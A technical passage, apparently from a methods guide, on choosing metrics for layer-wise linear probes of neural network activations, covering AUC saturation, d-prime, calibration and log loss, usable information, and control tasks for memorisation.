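In the untrained model, no construct reached an accuracy of 0.99. At every trained checkpoint, between 145 and 148 of the 164 did, and the lowest accuracy was 0.902. AUC didn't distinguish the trained checkpoints any better, with a median of 1.000 at each one.

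The margin is the signed distance of a held-out prompt from the probe's decision boundary, positive when the prompt is on the correct side. Between the first two trained checkpoints, the margin rose for 128 of the 164 constructs, and by the last checkpoint it had fallen again for 149. Neither accuracy nor AUC shows this rise and fall.

Wilam concludes that accuracies so close to the ceiling cannot be used to rank constructs, layers or checkpoints. The conclusion about layers is an extrapolation, because the experiment compares checkpoints at a single layer.

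*SkillEval* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing across layers. It scores instruction documents for AI agents by projecting the activations of Qwen3.5-9B onto directions learned from good and bad examples. For one property, whether a document clearly states when it should be used, AUC was 1.000 at all eight sampled layers, from layer 4 to layer 32. The average gap between the standardised scores of matched good and bad documents still varied, and was largest at layer 16.

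In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors in the reasoning of four models. Their probes distinguished final answers that were correct despite these errors from answers that followed correct reasoning. AUC stayed near 1 across most layers and was between 0.998 and 1.000 at the best ones. To pick those layers, they also used calibration error, which still changed with depth.

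Whether a flat curve is a problem depends on the researcher's goal. Llorente-Saguer found that in three of four model families, probes for harmful intent exceeded an AUC of 0.92 in the early layers and stayed near the ceiling after that. This is convenient for building a detector, since the choice of layer hardly matters, but it leaves only the first few layers to examine when the goal is to find where the property becomes available. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes a similar problem with accuracy in image classifiers, where all the layers from the start of the plateau to the output look identical.

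When AUC reaches its ceiling, switching to another metric does not always help. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) plots AUC and squared error for probes on a network that works with Sudoku grids. For one family of 243 probes, AUC reached about 1.0 at layer 4 and stayed there. The squared error between the probes' probabilities and the labels fell close to zero at the same layer and also stayed there, because it cannot go below zero.

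### Computing d′ from held-out scores

The most direct remedy is to fit the probe on the training data, score the held-out items, and compute

$$d' = \frac{\bar{s}_1 - \bar{s}_0}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(v_1 + v_0)}}$$

Here $\bar{s}_1$ and $\bar{s}_0$ are the mean scores of the positives and negatives, and $v_1$ and $v_0$ are the variances within each class. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by 10 or adding a constant to all the scores leaves $d'$ unchanged, so $d'$ needs no threshold and, unlike the raw difference in means, can be compared between layers of different scale.

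The scores have to come from held-out items, since training scores can show a large separation even for random labels. Ying and colleagues compute the largest separation any direction can achieve on the half of the data used for fitting, and report values above 20 on every task. A true $d'$ of 20 would mean essentially no errors on any test set of feasible size, so overfitting probably explains much of that number, though their theory only requires the value to be large. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) applies the formula above to training activations and takes the absolute value of the difference. Keeping the sign is better for a layer-wise curve, for the same reason that a supervised probe's AUC should not be folded.

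If the scores are normal and $d'$ is computed from the average of the two class variances, as Ying and colleagues define it, the AUC formula is exact even when the variances differ. This is because the difference between a random positive and a random negative has variance $v_1 + v_0$ whether or not the two are equal. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* warns that the formula assumes equal class covariances, but with this definition it doesn't need them. Unequal variances do break the link between $d'$ and the other two columns of the table. For example, when $d' = 2$, AUC is 0.921, and with equal variances the true-positive rate at 1% false positives is 0.37. If one class has three times the standard deviation of the other, that rate is 0.76 when the positives are more spread out and 0.006 when the negatives are. Anyone who plans to use the probe as a detector should measure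 the detection rate instead of deriving it from $d'$.

Heavy tails are worse, because one extreme score can inflate a variance. The eight scores in the earlier AUC example have a $d'$ of 2.36. Raising the highest positive score by 100 moves it further from the negatives and leaves AUC at 0.9375, but $d'$ falls to 0.76. A histogram of the scores at a few layers will show whether they have such outliers.

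### Converting AUC back into a separation

If extreme scores are the problem, the AUC formula can be inverted:

$$d'_{\mathrm{AUC}} = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC})$$

This stretches out the top of the scale, so AUCs of 0.983 and 0.998 become about 3 and 4. It depends only on ranks, so outliers have little effect. In the example, it is 2.17 both before and after the change. The scores themselves don't have to be normal, as long as some increasing transformation would make both classes normal.

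$d'_{\mathrm{AUC}}$ contains no more information than AUC. It is infinite when AUC is 1, and when AUC is just below 1 it depends on one or two misordered pairs, so it is least reliable at the layers where AUC has saturated. It is most useful as a check on the direct $d'$, which is computed from means and variances. If the two differ greatly at layers where AUC is still below about 0.99, the scores are far from normal, and there is little reason to trust the direct $d'$ at the saturated layers.

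### The Fisher ratio

The Fisher ratio compares the variance between classes with the variance within them. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of networks for tabular data, computes it at each layer as

$$F = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(S_b)}{\mathrm{tr}(S_w)}$$

The matrix $S_b$ measures how far the class means lie from the overall mean, weighted by class size, and $S_w$ measures how far the items lie from their own class mean. The trace of each matrix sums this variation over all dimensions. Computing the traces requires no probe and works for any number of classes.

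For a probe's scores on two classes of equal size, the ratio is $d'^2/4$, so it ranks the layers in the same order as $|d'|$. (Some textbooks divide by the sum of the two variances, which gives $d'^2/2$.) The ratio is a different quantity when computed on whole activations, because every dimension adds to the denominator, including those a probe would ignore. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions, each with a variance of 1 within the classes, and the class means differ by 5 along one of them. A probe along that dimension has an AUC of 0.9998, but $F$ is only about 0.0015. A few dimensions with very large variance can also dominate the ratio.

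In *EMOTION2SKILL*, Lin, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared the ratio with accuracy in a task with 27 emotion categories, using activations from Qwen3-8B. Both peaked at layer 24, where the ratio was 2.08 and accuracy was 37.2%. But from layer 20 to layer 22, the ratio fell from 1.52 to 1.21 while accuracy rose from 21.7% to 30.5%. This may be because a few categories far from the rest can raise the ratio while the others still overlap. Lin and colleagues treat the ratio as a diagnostic and choose their layer by validation accuracy, which seems right when accuracy is far below its ceiling.

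Aiersilan got better results with a related measure, the distance between the class means divided by the spread within the classes. For Llama on TruthfulQA, this ratio rose through the early blocks and levelled off roughly where probe performance peaked.

### The probe's margin

Wilam's margin comes at no extra cost, since any linear probe already produces it. With labels $y_i$ of +1 and −1, the average margin over $n$ held-out items is

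$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

When the classes are equally large, the offset cancels and $M$ equals half the difference between the two mean scores. This is half the numerator of $d'$, not divided by the standard deviation. In Wilam's figures, an accuracy of 0.653 corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.8, so the average item would be 0.4 standard deviations on the correct side. The median margin in the untrained model was 3.2, but this is in the probe's own score units, not standard deviations.

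These units depend on the length of $w$, and so on the penalty. If a hyperplane can separate the training items perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty has no solution, because making $w$ longer always lowers the loss. The margin then grows until the software stops. Separable training data are common. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested six datasets at 28 layers each and found a separating hyperplane for 152 of the 168 combinations. When the data are separable, the penalty or the number of training steps largely determines the size of the margin. Margins from two papers are comparable only if both used the same penalty and standardised the activations in the same way.

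Even within one paper, a change in margin can have more than one cause. Wilam notes that the margin changes direction at the same point in training where the raw size of the model's response starts to fall. The constructs may have become harder to separate after that point, or the activations may have shrunk while the penalty kept the weights from growing enough to compensate. Dividing the margin by the within-class standard deviation of the scores, which gives $d'/2$, would help distinguish these explanations.

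Han and colleagues do standardise their gap, but they divide by the standard deviation of all training scores, positives and negatives together. That figure contains the gap itself. For two equal classes, Ying and colleagues give the total variance as the variance within the classes plus a quarter of the squared distance between the means. The standardised gap is therefore

$$\frac{d'}{\sqrt{1 + d'^2/4}}$$

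which can never exceed 2. It is 1.86 at $d' = 5$ and 1.96 at $d' = 10$. The largest gap that Han and colleagues report, 1.939, is already close to this ceiling, so their measure is saturating too.

Their data also suggest that the gap can mislead when the spread is taken from the training set. For another property, whether a document covers likely failures, AUC peaked at 0.992 at layers 4 and 8, while the gap was largest at layer 32. If the held-out documents are more spread out at layer 32 than the training documents were, their classes can overlap more even though their means are further apart. Computing the spread from the held-out variance within each class avoids this problem.

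### When the scale itself changes

Activation vectors usually get longer with depth, and this alone can make a projection curve rise. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which follows traits passed down through a series of language models, projects activations onto a trait direction at all 28 layers. The mean projection rises from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156.2 at layer 27, but most of this increase comes from the residual-stream vectors getting longer. As a share of vector length, the projection is 0.19 at layer 8, 0.33 at layer 14, and 0.42 at both layer 16 and layer 24. The trait is therefore flat from the middle layers onwards, although the raw curve makes it appear to strengthen almost to the end.

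Lengths can also vary between prompts at one layer. In the Qwen2.5 models, Llorente-Saguer's projection scores fell below an AUC of 0.80 in a stretch between layers 2 and 20. A score based on angles, which do not depend on length, stayed above 0.95 throughout. The information was therefore present at those layers, and differences in length between prompts may have lowered the projection scores.

Standardising can make a response appear to grow while its raw size shrinks. Wilam found this in measurements of individual neurons, after dividing each neuron's response to a construct by the neuron's usual spread on ordinary code. That spread shrank during training, so the standardised size rose for 144 of 169 constructs even though the raw size fell for 148. For the `for` loop, the raw size fell from 184.5 at the first checkpoint to 96.0 at the last, while the standardised size rose from 239.6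 to 251.5. Wilam's rule is to read size in raw units.

$d'$ is the difference between the class means divided by the within-class spread, so it can rise because the classes move apart or because each becomes more compact. Either change makes the label easier to decode, so $d'$ is the right measure for a claim about decoding. But a rise in $d'$ doesn't show that a layer writes more of the property into the residual stream. For that claim, one should plot the difference in means and the within-class spread as separate curves, each divided by the average length of the layer's activations.

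### Making the task harder instead

The other remedy is to keep AUC and find examples on which the probe makes mistakes. In Aiersilan's results on TruthfulQA, the best AUCs of the linear probes were between 0.904 and 0.915, with peaks at blocks 13 and 16 of 32 and block 19 of 28. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, the best AUCs were between 0.921 and 0.960. These curves stay below the ceiling, so their peaks are not ties broken at random.

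A contrast that looks harder to a person may not be harder for the probe. Wilam also used probes to distinguish two grammatical roles of the same token, such as `for` in a loop and `for` inside a list comprehension. AUC was between 0.68 and 0.75 in the untrained model, and its median was 0.999 from the first trained checkpoint onwards.

Adding random noise to the scores is easier, but for normal scores the resulting AUC is only another way of reporting $d'$. If the noise has twice the standard deviation of the scores within each class, $d'$ shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$. Layers with a $d'$ of 5 and 6 then have AUCs of 0.943 and 0.971 instead of 0.9998 and 0.99999. This separates them on the plot but ranks them in the same order as $d'$. Adding noise to the text, by deleting words or shortening the context, makes the task itself harder because it changes what the network has to compute.

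A harder task is the better choice when the probe will have to handle hard cases. If the probe classifies every held-out item correctly, $d'$ describes the bulk of each class but is not a reliable guide to the rare items in between, which are the ones a detector would get wrong. A harder task is also better when AUC is already near 1 in the first few layers, as in Han and colleagues' example. An early ceiling suggests that a superficial cue may separate the classes, in which case a rising $d'$ could simply mean that later layers represent this cue more strongly. Harder examples in which the cue is the same for both classes rule this out.

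Changing the metric is better than switching to a harder dataset when the question concerns these particular items. A new dataset usually changes what the label means as well as the difficulty. For example, the block where a probe best detects plausible misconceptions may differ from the block where it best detects the wrong capital of France. Where suitable hard examples exist, it also helps to use both, since $d'$ on a task with some errors can be checked against AUC at every layer.

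## Use log loss and calibration to read a probe's probabilities

A logistic-regression probe turns each score into a probability, but AUC and $d'$ don't use these probabilities. Multiplying every score by 10 changes neither metric, although it can move probabilities from near 0.5 to near 0 or 1. Log loss, the Brier score and calibration error all use the probabilities. They depend on both the layer and how the researcher fitted the probe, so a researcher who plots them across layers has to separate the two effects.

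### Log loss, the Brier score and calibration error

For each of $n$ held-out items, let $p_i$ be the probe's probability that the item is positive, $y_i$ its label (1 or 0), and $q_i$ the probability the probe gives to the true label. Then

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \log_2 q_i, \qquad \text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. A probe that ignores the activations and always states the share of positives, $\pi$, has a log loss equal to the entropy of the labels. This is 1 bit for balanced classes and 0.88 bits when 30% of items are positive. A log loss above that baseline is worse than having no activations at all. (Most software reports log loss in nats; dividing by 0.693 gives bits.)

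Log loss and the Brier score differ most on confident mistakes. If a probe gives the true label a probability of one in a million, the log loss for that item is about 20 bits, while the Brier score is just under its maximum of 1. Log loss can therefore depend heavily on a few items.

Meteorologists, who introduced the Brier score for weather forecasts, split it into three parts. Put all items with the same stated probability $p_k$ into a group, and let $n_k$ be the group's size and $o_k$ its observed share of positives. Then

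$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(o_k - \pi)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\pi(1-\pi)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how well the groups separate positives from negatives, regardless of the probabilities the probe assigns to them. Uncertainty depends only on the labels. Log loss has the same structure. It equals the entropy of the labels, minus the information the groups provide about the label, plus a penalty for miscalibration.

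Real probes rarely state exactly the same probability twice, so in practice researchers sort items into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the mean stated probability $\bar p_b$ in a bin and the observed frequency $o_b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert o_b - \bar p_b \rvert$$

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) notes that ECE is sensitive to bin size. ECE is also biased upward on small test sets, because the observed frequencies in the bins fluctuate by chance. A perfectly calibrated probe that spreads 100 items evenly over ten bins will have an ECE of about 0.10 on average, or about 0.03 with 1,000 items. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) therefore uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures and ECE as a secondary one.

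### Two layers that differ only in confidence

Suppose the classes are balanced, and the probe gives every true label a probability of 0.51 at layer A and 0.99 at layer B.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| AUC | 1 | 1 |
| Log loss (bits) | 0.97 | 0.015 |
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.0001 |
| Reliability | 0.240 | 0.0001 |
| Resolution | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0.49 | 0.01 |
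| ECE, five equal-width bins | 0 | 0.01 |

Log loss makes layer A look barely better than a coin flip and layer B look nearly perfect. But resolution is 0.25, the maximum, at both layers, and their Brier scores differ only because their reliability differs.

The last two rows show how much the number of bins can change the calibration error. With ten bins, layer A's probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 fall on either side of a boundary. With five, they share a bin in which the mean probability and the observed frequency are both 0.5, so the error is zero. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) instead bins confidence in the predicted class, which would give an error of 0.49 here with either number of bins.

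The scores are ±0.04 at layer A and ±4.6 at layer B, so multiplying layer A's scores by about 115 makes them match layer B's. A researcher can fit such a multiplier on held-out items. Because these classes are perfectly separated, the best multiplier is infinite at both layers, and both log losses go to zero. A standard safeguard replaces the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets. With 50 calibration items per class, the fitted multiplier then gives every true label a probability of 0.98, and log loss is 0.028 bits at both layers. The original gap came from how the two probes were fitted and isn't evidence about the representations.

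### Why raw confidence varies from layer to layer

Gaps of this kind arise easily in a layer sweep. If the training data are separable, an unpenalised probe's weights keep growing until the optimiser stops, and its confidence grows with them. As it becomes more confident, its mistakes on held-out items add more and more to the log loss.

A penalty stops the growth, but the confidence at which it stops depends on how long the activations are. Suppose all positives at a layer have an activation of $+x$ along one axis and all negatives $-x$. The weight stops growing when a further increase would add as much penalty as it saves in loss. If the probe gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 at that point, making the activations 75 times longer under the same penalty raises the probability to 0.99. Residual-stream vectors get much longer with depth, so a fall in raw log loss across layers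 may only reflect their growth.

Standardising each dimension removes this effect, which is why *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) calls the step essential. But the penalty still isn't fully equal across layers. If 100 standardised dimensions all carry copies of one signal, the probe can spread its weight over them, which cuts the penalty to a hundredth of what it would be with one dimension. A probe will therefore tend to be more confident on a layer with much redundancy than on one that holds the same signal in a single dimension.

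*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models of satellite images, uses the penalty selected for accuracy in a sweep and doesn't retune it for calibration, so that any miscalibration will reflect the encoder and the probe. This prevents tuning toward the calibration metric, but the penalty still determines the length of $w$, so it also determines part of the miscalibration that the study measures.

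### Recalibrate each layer, then compare log loss

The remedy is to refit the scale of the scores at every layer before computing log loss. Platt scaling replaces the score $s$ with $as + c$ and fits $a$ and $c$ by minimising log loss on items not used to train the probe. Temperature scaling fits only the multiplier, so it leaves every prediction on the same side of 0.5. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function, which is more flexible but needs more data and can give different scores the same probability.

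Platt scaling is the best default for a sweep over layers, because it has only two parameters and also corrects a misplaced threshold. It requires separate data for fitting, recalibrating and testing the probe, and each of these splits should contain the same items at every layer. *Beyond Accuracy* reserves 400 items for recalibration alone. The multiplier $a$ should be constrained so that it can't go negative, because a negative value would reverse the probe's ranking and hide a failure, much as a folded AUC does.

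Recalibration can change which of two methods looks better. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) compared a probe on a language model's activations with the model's own probability for its top answer. For SmolLM3-3B the AUCs were almost equal, at 0.789 and 0.791. Before recalibration, the probe had the better ECE, at 0.035 compared with 0.093 for the model's own probability. Recalibration reversed the order, giving 0.031 for the probe and 0.024 for the model's own probability.

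Recalibrated log loss keeps falling at class separations where AUC has nearly stopped changing. For balanced classes with normal scores of equal variance, the lowest achievable log loss is 0.84 bits at $d' = 1$, 0.51 at 2, 0.24 at 3, 0.09 at 4 and 0.025 at 5. Log loss also saturates beyond $d' = 5$, or earlier if the calibration set is small. Its advantages over $d'$ are that it has a natural zero (the entropy of the labels), applies to any number of classes and connects directly to information theory.

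The raw log loss is also worth plotting, because the gap between it and the recalibrated curve shows how much loss the probe's poor scaling adds. If that gap changes with depth, the raw curve is unsuitable for comparing layers.

### What calibration error shows on its own

A probe that gives every item a probability equal to the share of positives is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish positives from negatives. A probe can also separate the classes completely and still have a high calibration error, as the probe on layer A in the example did with an error of 0.49. Calibration error therefore can't show whether a layer contains the property.

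In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on all 36 layers of an event-forecasting language model to predict whether its forecasts would turn out to be correct. They measured the Brier score at each layer instead of ECE, because a probe near chance trivially has a low ECE. The Brier score was best in the middle to late layers, roughly where AUC was also best.

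The same sweep suggests that calibration depends more on the probe than on the layer. Sarfati and colleagues tried several ways of combining activations across tokens. Probes that used a learned weighted average separated correct from incorrect forecasts well but were persistently overconfident. Probes that used the activations' covariance across tokens separated them about as well and were much better calibrated.

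*Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief* (2025) found that both ECE and AUC were best in the last few layers of two models on school mathematics problems. Its method aggregates beliefs from the hidden states over a range of layers instead of using a separate probe for each layer, so its result about depth doesn't directly contradict the other study's. In both studies, the calibration measure pointed to about the same layers as AUC, so it gave no separate evidence about where the information is.

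When ECE and the Brier score disagree, the Brier score's three-part split usually explains why. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a probe with a hidden layer had a lower ECE than a linear probe after Platt scaling (0.039 against 0.072) but a worse Brier score (0.196 against 0.184). The uncertainty term is the same for both probes, so the linear probe almost certainly had higher resolution. Its result is the better one here for choosing between representations, despite its larger calibration error.

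The proper use of ECE is to check whether a probe's probabilities can be relied on as stated, for instance when a monitor has to act on "80% likely to be false". ECE is a poor criterion for choosing a layer, even when AUC is at its ceiling, because a two-parameter correction can remove most of the differences it measures.

### Probabilities on new kinds of text

Calibration is usually more fragile than ranking. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four language models to distinguish correct from wrong answers to medical exam questions. They trained the probes on textbook-style texts, then tested them on the same held-out facts written in that style and rewritten in the styles of a patient, a clinical note and an internet user.

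At each model's best layer, AUC was between 0.73 and 0.80 on textbook style, and it fell by about 0.10 on average in the other styles. ECE was between 0.19 and 0.27 on textbook style and between 0.26 and 0.40 elsewhere. The probes had 800 training items and at least 2,304 dimensions, so a hyperplane could almost certainly separate the training set. The weights therefore probably grew too large, which would explain why ECE was high even on textbook style, the style the probes were trained on.

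The best threshold for the Llama model's probe was a probability of 0.64 on textbook style, 0.97 on patient style, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on internet style. These thresholds come from the test items themselves and are somewhat noisy, but differences this large mean the scores had shifted. For one exam question, the probe gave the correct answer a 0.003 probability of being correct, a log loss of 8.4 bits. Platt scaling raised that probability to 0.249, which reduced the log loss to 2.0 bits.

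Across all models and styles, Platt scaling reduced the mean ECE from 0.341 to 0.135, while isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.234. Mishra and colleagues conclude that recalibration is necessary but not sufficient, since 15 of the 16 combinations still had an ECE above 0.05, a common standard for good calibration. But with about 100 test items and ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe would usually exceed 0.05, so much of the remaining 0.135 may be noise.

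Sarfati and colleagues saw a similar deterioration from a better starting point. Their covariance probe at layer 21 had an ECE of 0.044 on the usual test questions, 0.064 on sports questions and 0.140 on questions from a different news source. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), which tests whole image classifiers rather than probes, found that recalibration on ordinary images helps under mild corruption but can worsen calibration under severe shifts.

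A low ECE on new data can also be a coincidence. *Calibrating LLM Judges* studies models that grade other models' answers. Its probes had lower calibration error than other methods on one new benchmark but not on another, where the judges were more accurate and the high confidence they stated in words happened to match their accuracy.

To see how a shift has affected a layer, one can compute log loss on the new data twice, once with the old recalibration and once with $a$ and $c$ refitted on labelled items from the new data. If refitting brings log loss back to its former level, the direction still separates the classes and only the scale or offset of the scores has changed. Anyone running the probe as a monitor without new labels can't refit it, so the log loss with the old recalibration is the one that applies.

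### Usable information

Log loss also gives a precise meaning to the claim that a layer contains information about a label. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. The usable information in an activation $h$ about a label $Y$ is the drop in the lowest achievable log loss when the predictor is allowed to see $h$:

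$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest expected log loss without any input. For a linear probe with only an offset, this is the entropy of the labels. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$ is the lowest expected log loss with the activation $h$ as input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

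The data processing inequality implies that a layer's activations, taken over all token positions, cannot have more mutual information with the label than the input has. But usable information can increase with depth. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which completely determines the plain text. A reader with limited computing power can predict far more from the plain text than from the encrypted message, so decryption creates usable information.

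A small network can do the same for a linear probe. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The layer determines the label, so their mutual information is 1 bit. No linear probe can get a log loss below 1 bit, so linear usable information is 0. If the next layer computes the product of the two coordinates, a linear probe can predict the label perfectly from it, and usable information rises to 1 bit.

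Usable information is also a lower bound on mutual information. A restricted set of predictors cannot achieve a lower expected loss than the set of all predictors, and a probe fitted to finite data cannot achieve a lower expected loss than the best member of its own set. With $L$ for the fitted probe's expected log loss on new items,

$$I(h; Y) \;\ge\; I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) \;\ge\; H(Y) - L$$

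The gap on the left is information in a form the probe cannot read. The gap on the right comes from too little data or a bad fit, and recalibration narrows it. Usable information is never negative in theory, so a negative estimate only reflects fitting on finite data, as *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) points out for a closely related measure.

*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) plots this quantity by layer. At each layer, they fit a linear probe to predict the next token of a reference answer, and subtract its log loss from that of a classifier with no input. In the base model, the difference was already positive in the early layers, rose with depth and then levelled off. Dai and colleagues treat the curve as a lower bound because they expect the model's own output matrix to predict the token better at the last layer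 than their rank-limited probe.

Usable information depends on the dataset as well as the layer. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained transformers to combine the results of simulated studies and probed them for a quantity the task requires. He measured $R^2$, the share of variance explained, which Xu and colleagues show is a form of usable information. On shifted data, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but this alone does not show that the representation was worse, because the highest $R^2$ that any predictor could reach from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47.

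### When accuracy and log loss disagree about information

Zhang and colleagues compared the two measures. They trained five versions of a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text) that reasons partly in vectors instead of words. They then used linear probes to predict the answer letters of 191 multiple-choice questions from the activation that produces the answer. The lower bound is the entropy of the labels, 1.83 bits, minus the log loss, or zero if the difference is negative.

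| Version | Probe accuracy | Log loss (bits) | Lower bound on information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | 69.1% | 1.66 | 0.17 |
| N-LVR | 66.0% | 1.89 | 0 |
| D-LVR | 64.9% | 1.62 | 0.21 |
| P-LVR-2 | 50.2% | 2.82 | 0 |
| P-LVR-3 | 48.7% | 2.79 | 0 |

The difference in accuracy between N-LVR and D-LVR is well within the standard errors, but D-LVR has the highest bound and N-LVR has none. Across the five versions, the model's own accuracy on the questions had a correlation of 0.98 with probe accuracy, −0.96 with log loss and 0.58 with the bound. These correlations rest on only five points, and the bound's correlation is the weakest partly because three of the five bounds were set to zero, which discards their order.

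The N-LVR probe seems overconfident, although Zhang and colleagues read it as accurate but uncertain. An uncertain probe would have a log loss near the entropy of the labels, but this probe's log loss is higher. A probe that is right two times in three can only have a log loss that high if it is confident in many of its mistakes. Overconfidence is likely here because each probe had 2,048 dimensions and only about 153 training questions.

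A rough calculation supports this. If the N-LVR probe gave 66% to the option it chose and split the rest evenly among the other three, its log loss would be about 1.46 bits and the bound would be 0.36 instead of 0. Applying the same rule to D-LVR gives a bound of 0.34. The large difference between the two versions was therefore probably a difference in calibration, which recalibrated log loss would have removed.

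### Should the probe be as strong as possible?

If the aim is to measure how much information a layer contains, the best probe is the one with the lowest log loss, however complex it is, because a lower log loss always gives a tighter lower bound on that information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues for choosing probes this way. Many researchers prefer simple probes because a complex one might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the representation encodes. Pimentel and colleagues call the distinction between learning the task and revealing what is encoded a false dichotomy, since a probe can only learn to predict the label from a representation that contains information about it.

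Pimentel and colleagues tested the approach on BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it. They trained deep networks to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, either from BERT's vectors or from fastText's, which don't change with context. BERT gave the higher estimate of information in only five languages, and in Turkish its estimate was 0.13 bits lower than fastText's. In theory BERT's vectors cannot contain less information, because BERT's vector for a word almost certainly identifies the word, and so contains everything that fastText's vector does. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to finite training data.

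By its own logic, the argument also can't be used to compare layers, as Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge. As long as different sentences get different vectors, a vector that depends on the whole sentence contains all the information in the sentence. The true mutual information would then be constant from the first layer at which a token has access to the full text. Any variation in the measured values after that layer would come from how closely each layer's probe approaches that constant. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from perfect probes but nothing about the representation, and that future work should define ease of extraction more rigorously.

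Xu and colleagues' theory of usable information offers one such definition, and has been mentioned as a possible exception to the lack of attempts. Usable information is defined relative to a chosen probe family $\mathcal{V}$, so "This layer has 0.4 bits more linearly usable information than the previous one" is meaningful even if both layers contain the same total information. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) accepts the tightest bound as its criterion for choosing a probe, but concedes that the real interest is in how a representation is structured. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) recommends comparing a probe with a randomised control instead of relying on log loss alone.

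A linear probe should supply the main layer-wise curve, and a probe with a hidden layer can supply a second one. If the second curve has a clearly lower log loss at some layer of the network, that layer holds information in a form that a linear probe cannot extract. If it doesn't, the layer may still hold such information, because a larger probe can do worse simply for lack of data. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, with 600 training examples, probes with one or two hidden layers had substantially higher calibration error than logistic regression in every domain tested.

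## Use control tasks and selectivity to check for memorisation

A probe can do well on held-out text by recognising words from its training data. Suppose the label is a word's part of speech. Most words in the test sentences also appear in the training data, and many English words nearly always have the same part of speech. If the probe can identify a word from its activation, it can learn each word's usual part of speech without using anything the network computed about grammar. It would still score well on accuracy, AUC, $d'$ and log loss. A control task measures how well the probe could do by memorising words alone.

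### How to build a control task

For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, draw a random tag for each word type, such as "run", and give it to all of that word's tokens (its individual occurrences in the text), whatever the context. If the random tag for "run" is "adjective", every "run" in the training and test data is labelled an adjective. The random tags come from the same set of 45 as the real ones, in about the same proportions. A second probe of the same kind then learns the random tags from the same activations.

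No rule connects words to their random tags, so the probe has to learn each pairing separately. On test tokens whose word occurred in training, it can succeed by identifying the word. On the others it can only guess. The highest possible control accuracy is therefore the share of test tokens whose word occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. The quantity to report is

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

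The recipe has to change somewhat for other labels. In dependency edge prediction, the probe has to find the word that a given word grammatically depends on, so the possible answers vary with the length of the sentence. Hewitt and Liang randomly assign each word type to attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probe for statistics of two or three consecutive tokens, such as how likely a token is after the previous one. Their controls give a random value to each distinct pair or triple.

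### Probes with equal accuracy and unequal selectivity

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model with two layers that take context into account. They used text from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
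| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The rank-10 probe compresses the activation to ten numbers before choosing a tag. All four probes score within 0.3 points of each other on the real task, but the large hidden-layer probe beats the ordinary linear probe by 21.6 points on random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes. The larger probe could have memorised words there, but these results don't prove that it did.

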